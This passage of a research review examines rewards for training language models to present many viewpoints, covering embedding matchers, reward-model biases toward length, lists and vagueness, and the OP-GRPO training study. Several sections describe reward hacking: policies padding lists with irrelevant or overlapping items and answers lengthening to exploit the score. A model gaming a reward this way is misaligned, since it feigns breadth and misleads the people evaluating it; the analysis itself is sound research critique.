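| LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.108 | 0.616 |
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.925 | 0.600 | 0.803 |
| LLM judge, Qwen3 8B | 0.945 | 0.600 | 0.816 |
| Embeddings, simple matching | 0.680 | 0.808 | 0.728 |
| Embeddings, greedy one-to-one matching | 0.955 | 0.833 | 0.909 |
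| Fine-tuned embeddings, greedy one-to-one matching | 0.990 | 0.867 | 0.944 |

The pairing procedure raised the accuracy of the embeddings from 0.728 to 0.909, and fine-tuning added only another 0.035. Both changes also improved the model that Fu and colleagues trained with the matcher. The embeddings were also faster, taking 0.12 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 seconds for the judges. Speed matters because the matcher has to score every sampled answer throughout training.

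The comparison with LLM judges doesn't show how a frontier model would do, because the largest judge had eight billion parameters and answered without a reasoning step. The instruction to accept implied viewpoints may also have lowered the judges' scores, since the test fails a whole question for one extra reference. The judges' low scores with three references are hard to explain. Surplus sentences can't be the main cause, since Qwen3 8B scored 0.60 both with no surplus sentence and with two.

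The figure of 0.944 is probably somewhat high as well. Fu and colleagues tried 16 thresholds with seven values of another setting on the test and reported the best result. With the other setting at its best value, accuracy ranged from 0.875 to 0.944 depending on the threshold. The test is also small. Each task's score is a multiple of 0.025, which would fit 40 questions per task, or 320 in total. In that case, the fine-tuned matcher got only 11 more questions right than the version without fine-tuning.

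A more basic limitation is that paraphrases are easier to match than the answers a policy writes. Each paraphrase fully expresses exactly one reference viewpoint. A policy's sentence may cover half of a viewpoint, combine two, reverse one, or raise a point that isn't in the reference set. Human judges might disagree about many of these cases, and a test built from paraphrases contains hardly any of them. Fu and colleagues make matching easier by training the policy to list its viewpoints one by one in the same format as the references, and by giving the matcher only that list.

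Training also changes which sentences the matcher has to judge. Suppose a matcher makes almost no mistakes on ordinary sentences but wrongly accepts 30% of vague ones. If vague sentences are rare at first, a test on typical sentences would barely show the weakness. But if these errors raise the reward, training makes vague sentences more common, and the matcher's error rate rises even though the matcher hasn't changed. To detect this, researchers would have to label samples of the policy's answers at several points in training and measure the matcher's accuracy on them.

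### Counting viewpoints and reading concessions

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder set of tests in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debate website where users arrange arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o expanded each opinion into five arguments of about 100 words each, borrowing the style and some details of related Reddit comments. Because the researchers knew which opinion each argument came from, they could generate test questions automatically. They tested 12 language models, mostly small open models but also GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on three tasks with 500 questions each.

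In the first task, a model read a passage made of several arguments and counted the distinct opinions. The best model gave the exact number 36.2% of the time. Nie and colleagues examined the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, and found that 71.5% of the counts were too high and 24.6% were too low. One passage had eight arguments that expressed four opinions, and four of the arguments were versions of the claim that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. The models seem to mistake a new example or a change of style for a new viewpoint.

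People weren't much better at this. They gave the exact number 44.0% of the time and were off by 1.01 on average, slightly more than GPT-4o mini's 0.94. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the "correct" count depends on how Kialo's users divided up a debate, and readers can reasonably divide it differently.

If the program that measures uniqueness in a reward overcounts viewpoints, it would count restatements as separate viewpoints, and the policy could repeat itself without a penalty. If designers overcount while compiling the reference set, a single argument takes up several entries. An answer may then get credit for only one of those entries unless it restates the argument in several ways. Undercounting penalises an answer for including two viewpoints that are close but distinct, such as the safety of pedestrians and the safety of cyclists.

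The second task was closer to what a matcher does. A model saw one expanded argument and all the opinions on its topic, and had to pick the opinion that the argument came from. The best model was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people. It chose an opinion on the correct side of the debate 95.0% of the time, so most of its mistakes were between opinions on the same side. For example, one argument said that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also brings money to local communities. The models could easily confuse "trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" with "trophy hunting benefits local communities".

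A matcher that confuses similar viewpoints still gets the balance between the two sides roughly right, but it can credit the wrong viewpoint within a side. A common argument might then earn the credit for a rarer one that resembles it. Training would do little to teach the policy the rarer argument, even though a coverage reward is meant to encourage such arguments.

In the third task, a model read a passage of mixed arguments and decided whether most of them were for or against the claim. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 76.4%, and people scored 85.6%. In 20 of the 34 passages that every model got wrong, the writer clearly conceded a point to the other side and then argued against that side. For instance, some arguments for legalising cannabis first mentioned health risks or high taxes, and the models often took those passages to be against legalisation.

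Nie and colleagues tested the overall direction of a passage, not whether a matcher credits the conceded point. But the same confusion would undermine a coverage reward that credits only asserted points, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's measure does. An answer on car-free streets might say, "Although some shopkeepers worry about deliveries, these fears are exaggerated." A matcher that missed the dismissal would count the delivery objection as asserted, and the model being trained would earn full credit for it.

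## Tests of reward models on longer, listed and vaguer answers

The general-purpose reward models that developers use for everyday chat have no list of viewpoints to check answers against. A coverage formula already encourages listing viewpoints, and a general-purpose reward model would add to that incentive if it gave higher scores to answers that only look broad.

In the earlier example with six reference viewpoints and a penalty of 0.02 per unmatched item, another item was worth adding if it had more than about an 11% chance of matching a new viewpoint. If a reward model adds even 0.015 for every extra item, whatever its content, that threshold falls to about 3%.

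### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers often win comparisons, but that alone doesn't prove a bias toward length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared summaries of the same articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. The extra words may have contained a fact that the shorter summary lacked.

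*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two explanations by comparing some answers with padded versions and others with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Three of the four LLM judges tended to choose the padded answer, while the fourth, Claude, slightly favoured the unpadded one. All four usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one. The first three could therefore recognise a more complete answer but also rewarded filler.

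Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied a stricter version of this idea to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They produced each pair of answers in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer so that it has more of one feature, for example more length.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result so that it has less of that feature.

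The scorer then compares the answers from steps 2 and 3. The comparison leaves out the original answer because rewriting can change the tone or introduce mistakes, and the score might reflect those changes instead of the feature. Both answers are rewrites, so most of these effects should cancel out.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two rates:

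skew = pairs in which the scorer favours the answer with more of the feature ÷ all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the scorer disagrees with the human majority ÷ all pairs

High skew in a reward model is a fault only if people don't share the preference. A reward model and the raters can also have equal skew and still disagree, because they may favour the feature in different pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models and the raters had similar skew but disagreed on about 41% of the pairs. Choosing at random would disagree with the majority of raters half the time.

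### Length and lists

The researchers tested four open reward models and three LLM judges. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%.

On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Average miscalibration was 39.4%. The four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so their results are not independent.

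The raters also favoured structured answers, such as those with lists, about as often as the reward models did, and miscalibration on this feature was only about 15%. In a sample of the reward models' training data, structured answers won 65.5% of their comparisons with unstructured ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a similar preference in votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. With length held constant, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points.

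A reward model that favours lists may be accurately reproducing a human preference for them. This is still a problem for a coverage reward, because a list of twenty shallow considerations has the same attractive format as a list of five good ones.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people tended to choose the more verbose answer in all three collections of human ratings it examined. Those answers came from ordinary use, where a longer answer often contains more information. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to lengthen answers without changing anything else, most people disliked the result. A reward model trained on ordinary ratings can therefore easily learn to reward length itself instead of the information that usually comes with it.

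*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used test data in which the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a scorer could beat chance by counting words. Zhao and colleagues also found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. Such a reward model would give a policy a strong incentive to lengthen short answers but little incentive to lengthen long ones.

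### Vague breadth

Of the five features, vagueness is the closest to superficial listing. Bharadwaj and colleagues define this bias as a preference for many non-specific claims over a few specific ones. They told GPT-4o to write the vaguer version as an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by touching briefly on a wider range of aspects. For the more specific version, it was to choose the most relevant aspect and explain it in depth at about the same length.

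The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also differed most from people on vagueness and length.

One question asked how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had studied generating clarifying questions. The specific answer described how models such as BERT and GPT variants had improved this work. The vague answer had eight headings, including "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", with only general remarks under each. Most human evaluators chose the specific answer, but the reward model chose the vague one.

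In this example the vague answer is also more structured, and the reward models nearly always scored structured answers higher. Rewriting an answer to mention more topics probably encourages headings and lists in other pairs too, so some of the measured preference for vagueness may be a preference for format. Unlike for the other features, three of the researchers judged the answers themselves, because the questions required knowledge of NLP research. They knew what the study was about, which may have made them more critical of vague answers.

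The result also doesn't carry over directly to contested questions. Suppose GPT-4o followed the same instructions for the question about car-free streets. The vague version might give each of the five considerations a sentence, while the specific one might discuss only pedestrian safety, at length. Their coverage would be 1.0 and 0.2, and a reader who wanted an overview could reasonably choose the vague one. The experiment is good evidence that reward models can give high scores to breadth without detail, but it doesn't show how much detail each viewpoint needs.

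### Retraining with counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding new pairs to the training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people rejected. They then trained the reward model to keep scoring the preferred answer higher, so that a worse answer wouldn't gain an advantage from being longer or vaguer.

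Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The effect varied greatly by feature:

| Feature | Change in skew (percentage points) | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
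| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. The reward models chose longer answers less often after retraining, but it isn't clear that they agreed with people more. Retraining may have made agreement slightly worse on structure, where the models had already matched people's preferences.

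In the added pairs, the version with the feature is always the rejected one. Because no pair has a broad overview as the better answer, the reward model could learn to penalize breadth itself. Designers of a coverage reward could add pairs in which the preferred answer briefly presents several relevant viewpoints and the rejected one lists irrelevant ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of rewriting but first searches for the features that a particular reward model overvalues. It found six such features and reduced the biases in three reward models.

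### When a correction goes too far

Curating training data against verbosity can reverse the length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, about 180 words on average, and a verbose version of the correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model without a length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was the short or the verbose version.

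An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. If this carries over to contested questions, such a model would penalise an answer for the length it needs to explain five viewpoints.

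Fein and colleagues rewrote only the verbose answers, so the gap may include effects of rewriting that the two-rewrite method is designed to cancel. The direction of the bias depends on the task. On a broad benchmark, one of the newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.27.

### Corrections at scoring time

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Most reward models turn the question and answer into a long vector of numbers, h, and calculate the score from it:

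score = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b are the same for every answer. Fein and colleagues change h. They average the vectors for verbose and concise answers separately, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They remove the part of h along this direction before calculating the score.

The length correction narrowed the score gap between verbose and concise answers in both the older model and the newer ones, even though their biases ran in opposite directions. When the researchers used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because removing agreement with users' mistakes also removed agreement with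 their correct suggestions.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene earlier in the calculation by fixing certain neurons at their median values during scoring. These neurons, less than 2% of the total, are the ones whose activity rises or falls most consistently with five surface features, including length, paragraph breaks and bold text.

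Shinoda and colleagues' method produced small gains on reward-model benchmarks. On a test where the better answer has the plainer style, it raised one model's accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% but lowered another's from 49.8% to 49.0%. A simple length penalty raised the second model's accuracy on that test to 59.6%, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% where the better answer had the more elaborate style. Their method largely avoided this trade-off, partly because its effects were smaller.

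*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights w instead. It prepares a correction for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence. For a new set of answers, it estimates which attributes affect the scores most and applies the corrections for them. This raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of the same benchmark. Before correction, these models were only slightly better than chance at choosing a better answer over a more elaborately styled one, so the problem was still common in open reward models in late 2026.

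All these methods require someone to decide which features shouldn't affect the score. This is hard for a coverage reward because completely removing the effect of length could also reduce the credit for a fuller answer.

Good results on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee good training either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that such tests can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the pressure to another feature. As with matchers, training changes which answers the scorer has to judge. In their training run, a length penalty shortened answers but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

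### Contested questions

None of the experiments on padding, lists or vagueness used contested questions with a known set of viewpoints. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *EVALUESTEER*. They had GPT-4o write answers that leaned towards opposite positions on questions about values, such as whether family is important. They then varied the style of each answer, including its length, and tested two reward models and four LLM judges.

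When given no information about the user, most of the scorers favoured verbose answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones. They also tended to favour secular positions over traditional ones. If developers combined such a scorer with a coverage reward, an answer could gain points for including a religious viewpoint but lose points for presenting it well. Each answer in the experiment leaned towards one position, so Ghate and colleagues couldn't test whether the scorers favour answers that cover more viewpoints.

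*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score the answer options to survey questions on social and political topics, then compared the scores with the opinions of different groups. The groups whose opinions best matched the scores tended to be the same across models. This could matter when an answer has room for only some of the viewpoints, but a model's scores for single opinions don't predict how it will score an answer that combines several.

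Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to answers to questions with known solutions, and all five reward models penalised it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. These models would probably discourage a policy from expressing doubt. But "some people disagree" differs from "I'm not sure" because it can sound confident while giving almost no information about the disagreement.

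Human ratings suggest that people want answers on controversial topics to be neutral but still have some substance. Movva and colleagues analysed PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, many about values and controversies. An answer's predicted win rate was 8 percentage points lower if it gave definitive opinions instead of staying neutral, and 14 points lower if it declined to give personal opinions on controversial topics. Answers that gave substantive information about abortion did better than those that avoided the question. These are correlations, and they don't show whether raters noticed how many viewpoints an answer contained.

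*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people rate balanced and one-sided answers on 20 political issues, but it tested people's reactions, not reward models. Researchers could give a reward model similar answers and vary coverage and format separately. For the street question, they could compare two considerations with five at the same length, then present the same five as prose and as a list. They could also add ten irrelevant considerations to the list. If the reward model scored that version highest, it would be rewarding the appearance of coverage.

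## A training experiment that rewards covering reference viewpoints

Tests on fixed answers can expose a scorer's weaknesses, but only training a model on the score can show which ones it will learn to exploit. Fu and colleagues did this with their method, Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization (OP-GRPO), on four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used the reference sets in OP-V2 and their one-to-one matcher. They wanted the models to present many viewpoints even when a prompt doesn't ask for them.

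### A list for the matcher and a summary for the reader

An OP-GRPO model writes every answer in two blocks. The first is a list of viewpoints, each consisting of the words "In the perspective of", a name and an explanation. The second summarizes the list for the user in ordinary prose. The matcher takes only the list as input. Fu and colleagues separated the two blocks because their matcher is less reliable when an answer mixes bullet points with free text.

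Before any reinforcement learning, Fu and colleagues trained the models to imitate 16,000 examples of this format, each a reference list followed by a summary. Qwen3-14B wrote the summaries by turning reference viewpoints from OP-V2 into natural paragraphs. This stage also taught the models what a reference list looks like, including how GPT-4, which wrote most of the entries, tends to phrase them. The GRPO stage then used 12,000 examples from OP-V2. In the run with the largest model, Qwen3-8B, responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long, and no part of the reward depended directly on length.

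A viewpoint in the list earns full credit even if the summary leaves it out. Apart from the tags that mark the list and the summary, the only part of the reward that connects them is worth at most 0.05 out of a maximum of 2.0. Even so, when Fu and colleagues scored summaries from successive stages of GRPO training, coverage of the references kept rising while the summaries stayed about the same length.

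### The three parts of the reward

The reward for an answer is a sum:

reward = coverage reward + uniqueness reward + format reward

A table of steps converts the list's coverage into a reward of up to 1.5.

| Coverage | Reward | Matches out of five | Matches out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 0.3 | not possible | 1 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 or 5 |
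| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| 0.8 or more | 1.5 | 4 or 5 | 8 to 10 |

With five reference viewpoints, matching four already earns the maximum reward, so matching the fifth adds nothing. With ten, a model can leave out two and still earn the maximum. The formula doesn't determine which two, but they will probably be the ones that are hardest for the model to produce, which may well be the less common considerations.

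Fu and colleagues chose a stepped reward over a proportional one to stabilise training and make it less sensitive to small fluctuations in similarity. It isn't clear that steps do this, because the matcher has already turned the similarities into yes-or-no decisions, and a step can make a wrong decision count for more. With ten references, a proportional reward would add 0.15 for each match, while a false match under the stepped reward adds either nothing or 0.3, depending on how many matches the answer already has.

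Uniqueness is the number of distinct viewpoints in the list divided by the total number listed. A program compares the listed viewpoints with one another and counts viewpoints whose similarity exceeds a threshold as one. The uniqueness reward also rises in steps, up to 0.3.

| Uniqueness | Reward | Repeats among five items | Repeats among ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.8, below 1 | 0.2 | not possible | 1 |
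| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0 | 2 or more | 4 or more |

The format reward is worth up to 0.2. Correct tags around the two blocks earn up to 0.1, lines that follow the template earn up to 0.05, and reusing the viewpoints' names in the summary earns up to 0.05. If the program detects nearly identical lines, it subtracts 0.2, no matter how many there are. The format reward can't fall below zero, so this penalty can cancel it but can't reduce the rest of the score.

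### What the steps encourage

Five invented answers to the question about car-free streets show how the terms combine. The question has five reference viewpoints. All the answers follow the format perfectly, and each repeat is close enough to its original to trigger the repeat penalty.

| Contents of the list | Items | Coverage reward | Uniqueness reward | Format reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
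| Four reference viewpoints | 4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| All five reference viewpoints | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Four reference viewpoints, six irrelevant points | 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Four reference viewpoints, one repeat | 5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Four reference viewpoints, one repeat, five irrelevant points | 10 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.7 |

An unmatched item does not lower the reward as long as it differs from the others. The reward measures uniqueness but not validity, so the third answer still gets a perfect score with six different irrelevant points.

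Irrelevant points can even raise the score. One repeat among five items gives a uniqueness of 0.8, which earns 0.1, while one repeat among ten gives 0.9, which earns 0.2. Adding a single irrelevant point to the five items would be enough to earn 0.2, because five distinct items out of six gives a uniqueness above 0.8.

An unmatched item carries no penalty, so under the earlier stopping rule, any item with some chance of reaching the next coverage step is worth adding. Only the risk of repetition discourages a longer list. In a list of six or more items, the first repeat subtracts 0.1 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for format, while reaching the next coverage step adds 0.3. Another item is therefore worth adding if it is more likely to reach the next step than to count as a repeat.

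The uniqueness term can influence training more than its size suggests, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If four sampled answers all reach the top coverage step, but one loses 0.1 for a repeat too loose to trigger the penalty, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73. Once most samples have enough matches, the uniqueness and format terms largely determine what the model learns.

### Results on the authors' own test

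The OP-V2 test set has 2,000 questions, grouped by number of reference viewpoints. Fu and colleagues scored answers with an entailment model, following the procedure in *Modular Pluralism*. The score is the average probability, in percent, that the answer entails a reference viewpoint, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that an answer covers half of the viewpoints.

| Model | Prompted for several views | After OP-GRPO |
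|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3 | 47.2 |

OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, below even the smallest trained model. Fu and colleagues also counted the questions on which the average probability was above 33%. The trained three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model exceeded that threshold on 78.9% of questions, compared with 31.5% for the prompted version.

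The largest trained model has more than five times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 3.3 points higher. This small difference suggests that the models mostly learned what kind of list scores well on the test, since size would probably matter more if the test mainly measured how many considerations a model can think of.

The trained three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model led the *Modular Pluralism* system by 11.9 points on questions with five references and by 5.1 on questions with ten. Fu and colleagues say that their models lose less than the baselines as the number of references grows, but that isn't true of this comparison.

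The researchers also had LLM judges rate the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. GPT-5.4 gave the trained Llama model an average of 4.65 and the prompted Qwen3-8B 4.37. Human annotators checked a subset of the ratings and largely agreed with them. But in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges differed from people most on vagueness and length, so a high LLM rating is weak evidence that a broad answer has substance.

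### How much the matcher contributed

The improvement over prompting combines the effects of the imitation stage and GRPO. To see how much of it depends on the reward, Fu and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using four versions of the matcher. The scores are again average entailment probabilities.

| Matcher used in the reward | Five references | Ten references |
|---|---|---|
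| Fine-tuned embeddings, one-to-one matching | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Original embeddings, one-to-one matching | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuned embeddings, simple matching | 39.4 | 29.8 |
| Original embeddings, simple matching | 30.1 | 25.2 |

The difference between the best and worst matchers is 24.5 points on questions with five references, so the quality of the reward matters. The untrained model scored 33.2 on these questions when prompted for several views, and the model trained with the worst matcher scored lower. On questions with ten references, the two scored about the same. Training on a coverage reward therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage than a good instruction.

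These differences are much larger than the paraphrase test suggested. Fine-tuning the embeddings raised accuracy on that test by only 0.035 but raised the trained model's score by 12.6 points. The paraphrase test is therefore a poor guide to how well a matcher will work in training, either because the paraphrases were too easy or because training amplified the matcher's errors.

### Longer answers without the uniqueness term

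Fu and colleagues also varied the weight of uniqueness relative to coverage, using the same Qwen2.5 model.

| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Entailment score, five references | Uniqueness, five references | Entailment score, ten references | Uniqueness, ten references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 53.9 | 91.4 | 42.1 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 (final version) | 54.6 | 97.7 | 42.3 | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 98.5 | 37.1 | 98.7 |
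| 1:1 | 43.7 | 99.0 | 32.0 | 99.2 |

Removing the uniqueness term hardly changed the entailment score, but it made the answers longer. Answer lengths were similar with and without the term for about 20 training steps. After that, answers kept getting longer in the run without the term, while those in the other run settled into a stable range. Fu and colleagues describe the growth as reward hacking.

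The evidence fits that description well. The longer answers covered no more than the shorter ones when measured by the entailment model, which was not part of the reward. About 90% of the viewpoints still counted as distinct, so the trained model was probably not just restating the same few points. It may have added points that matched no reference, or written more about each point.

Some of the pressure towards longer answers may have come from GRPO itself. Fu and colleagues used the standard version, which gives poor answers a smaller per-token penalty when they are long. Both runs had this bias, but answers kept getting longer only in the run without the uniqueness term, so the term evidently limited the growth. A version of GRPO without the bias might reduce the growth even without the term.

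Giving uniqueness more weight made coverage worse. Changing the ratio from 5:1 to 3:1 lowered the entailment score by more than five points and raised uniqueness by less than one point. This is probably because a short list is the safest way to avoid repetition. An answer with a single viewpoint has perfect uniqueness, whether or not the viewpoint matches a reference. A strong uniqueness term can therefore discourage a model from adding distinct viewpoints as well as from padding its answer.

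### Ten viewpoints for five references

Although the length stayed stable, the trained models still enumerated viewpoints in the two full answers that Fu and colleagues published. One answer, to a question from the group with five references, is about playing video games instead of working when there is no work to do, and it lists ten viewpoints. The other, to a question with ten references, is about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, and it lists thirteen viewpoints.

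Because the matcher pairs viewpoints one to one, at most five of the ten items in the video-game answer can match a reference. Its validity is at most 0.5, and the validity of the answer about stealing is at most 0.77. Neither answer would lose reward for its unmatched items.

An unmatched viewpoint can still be reasonable, since GPT-4 may have left it off the list, but some of the items seem to overlap. The video-game answer lists autonomy and a right to leisure, and under both it says that people may choose how to spend their free time. Its entries on happiness and a duty to self-care both make the point that gaming is relaxing. The other answer has separate entries for the government's right to property and the duty not to steal, and for the rule of law and the duty to uphold the law.

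Both answers list values, then rights, then duties, the three categories in ValuePrism. Both include a right to privacy. Fu and colleagues had removed many repeated entries from the reference sets, but the models still learned to state an idea once as a value and again as a right or duty.

Each viewpoint gets about a sentence in the summary, and some of these sentences don't make sense. The summary in the video-game answer includes a duty to put tasks before leisure, "especially when there's no immediate need for work". That reverses the argument, since having no work to do is a reason to relax. The list contains a more sensible version, and only the list counts towards coverage. The summary about stealing leaves out equality, although the list includes it. Under the formula, failing to reuse one of thirteen names lowers the score by less than 0.004.

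Two answers are too few to show how long the lists usually are, and GRPO may not have caused their length. The imitation stage had already taught the models to write complete reference lists, some with more than ten entries. Fu and colleagues tracked token counts during training, but a higher count could come from more viewpoints or from longer explanations. Counting listed and matched viewpoints before and after GRPO would show whether the reward made the models add items that match no reference viewpoint.

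### Advantages for the trained models in the comparison

The trained models lead on OP-V2 partly because the test references come from the same source as the training references. The models had therefore seen thousands of lists with the same structure and similar wording. GPT-5.4 answered without those examples, so its lower score doesn't mean that it knows fewer viewpoints than a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

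The prompts widened the gap between the trained and baseline models. When the researchers wanted several views from the baseline models, they told them to consider "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints". The references are values, rights and duties, so a model that followed the instruction closely would spend much of its answer on history and technology, which the references rarely mention. The researchers also tested a prompt without the request for several views, but it limited the model to a single paragraph. They asked the trained models for a "structured comprehensive analysis" and opinions. A fairer baseline would be an untrained model that is asked for the values, rights and duties at stake, or shown a few reference lists.

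The entailment test shares one of the reward's weaknesses. In the *Modular Pluralism* procedure, a reference counts as covered if any sentence in the answer entails it, so extra sentences can raise the score but never lower it.

Fu and colleagues point out that their models scored higher with shorter answers, but the lengths they give for these models count only the summary, not the list. By that count, their three smaller models averaged between 314 and 349 tokens, compared with 784 for the *Modular Pluralism* system, 806 for the prompted Llama model and 897 for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. In the video-game answer, the list has about 290 words and the summary about 270. If that is typical, the trained models write about 700 tokens in total, only slightly less than the baselines. The summary length is relevant for a user who sees only the summary, but the total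 matters for the compute needed to generate an answer and for the claim that the models cover more viewpoints without writing much more.

The researchers ran several checks that address part of this criticism. The trained models still beat prompted versions of themselves when other entailment models did the scoring. Their scores also barely changed across three wordings of the request: a friendly question, a request for arguments for and against, and a short instruction. The variance was about 0.04 to 0.05, which is a typical difference of only 0.2 points if the scores are percentages.

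They then translated the test questions into Chinese. On questions with five references, the trained three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 59.1 and the prompted version 36.8. In English, with the same entailment model, the scores were 71.6 and 50.0. The trained model did worse in Chinese, but its lead was about the same, so it had learned more than a set of English phrases.

The results are less impressive under a stricter check, where training still helped considerably but most answers failed. This check used one of the alternative entailment models and a pass mark of 50% instead of 33%. On questions with five references, the trained Qwen2.5 model passed 32.2% of the time and the prompted version 10.5%. On questions with ten, the rates were 10.5% and 4.3%.

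These checks vary the scorer, wording and language, but the viewpoints still come from OP-V2. They can't show whether a trained model covers viewpoints that someone else has collected.

### A benchmark with viewpoints from people

Fu and colleagues used the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which has 60 questions and takes its viewpoints from people's written opinions. An LLM judge reads a person's opinion and a model's answer, then predicts on a scale from 1 to 5 how well the answer represents that person. A viewpoint counts as covered if the average score among the people who hold it is at least 4.

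Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions, arguing that the original version favours an answer that takes a person's side over one that presents several perspectives. They tell the judge to check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, and not to penalise it automatically for including others. A bare mention isn't enough, because the score is only 3 if the matching perspective is "diluted, buried, or not central". They describe the result as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

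The change is defensible for a model meant to inform people with different views, but it moves the test closer to the training reward, which credits answers for including viewpoints. Someone might recognise their opinion in one sentence out of thirteen and still feel that the answer doesn't represent them, and the new instructions make that harder to detect. The scores also can't be compared with the averages of 0.35 to 0.41 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report for the models in their study.

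Even with an instruction that suits multi-perspective answers, GPT-5.4 scored higher than OP-GRPO, 0.441 to 0.428. With only 60 questions, that difference is too small to show which is better. Roughly matching GPT-5.4 is a good result for a model of at most eight billion parameters. But on OP-V2, the trained Qwen3-8B had led GPT-5.4 by eight points. That lead disappeared when the viewpoints came from people instead of GPT-4, so much of it probably came from learning what GPT-4's lists look like.

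## Training experiments with list and rubric rewards

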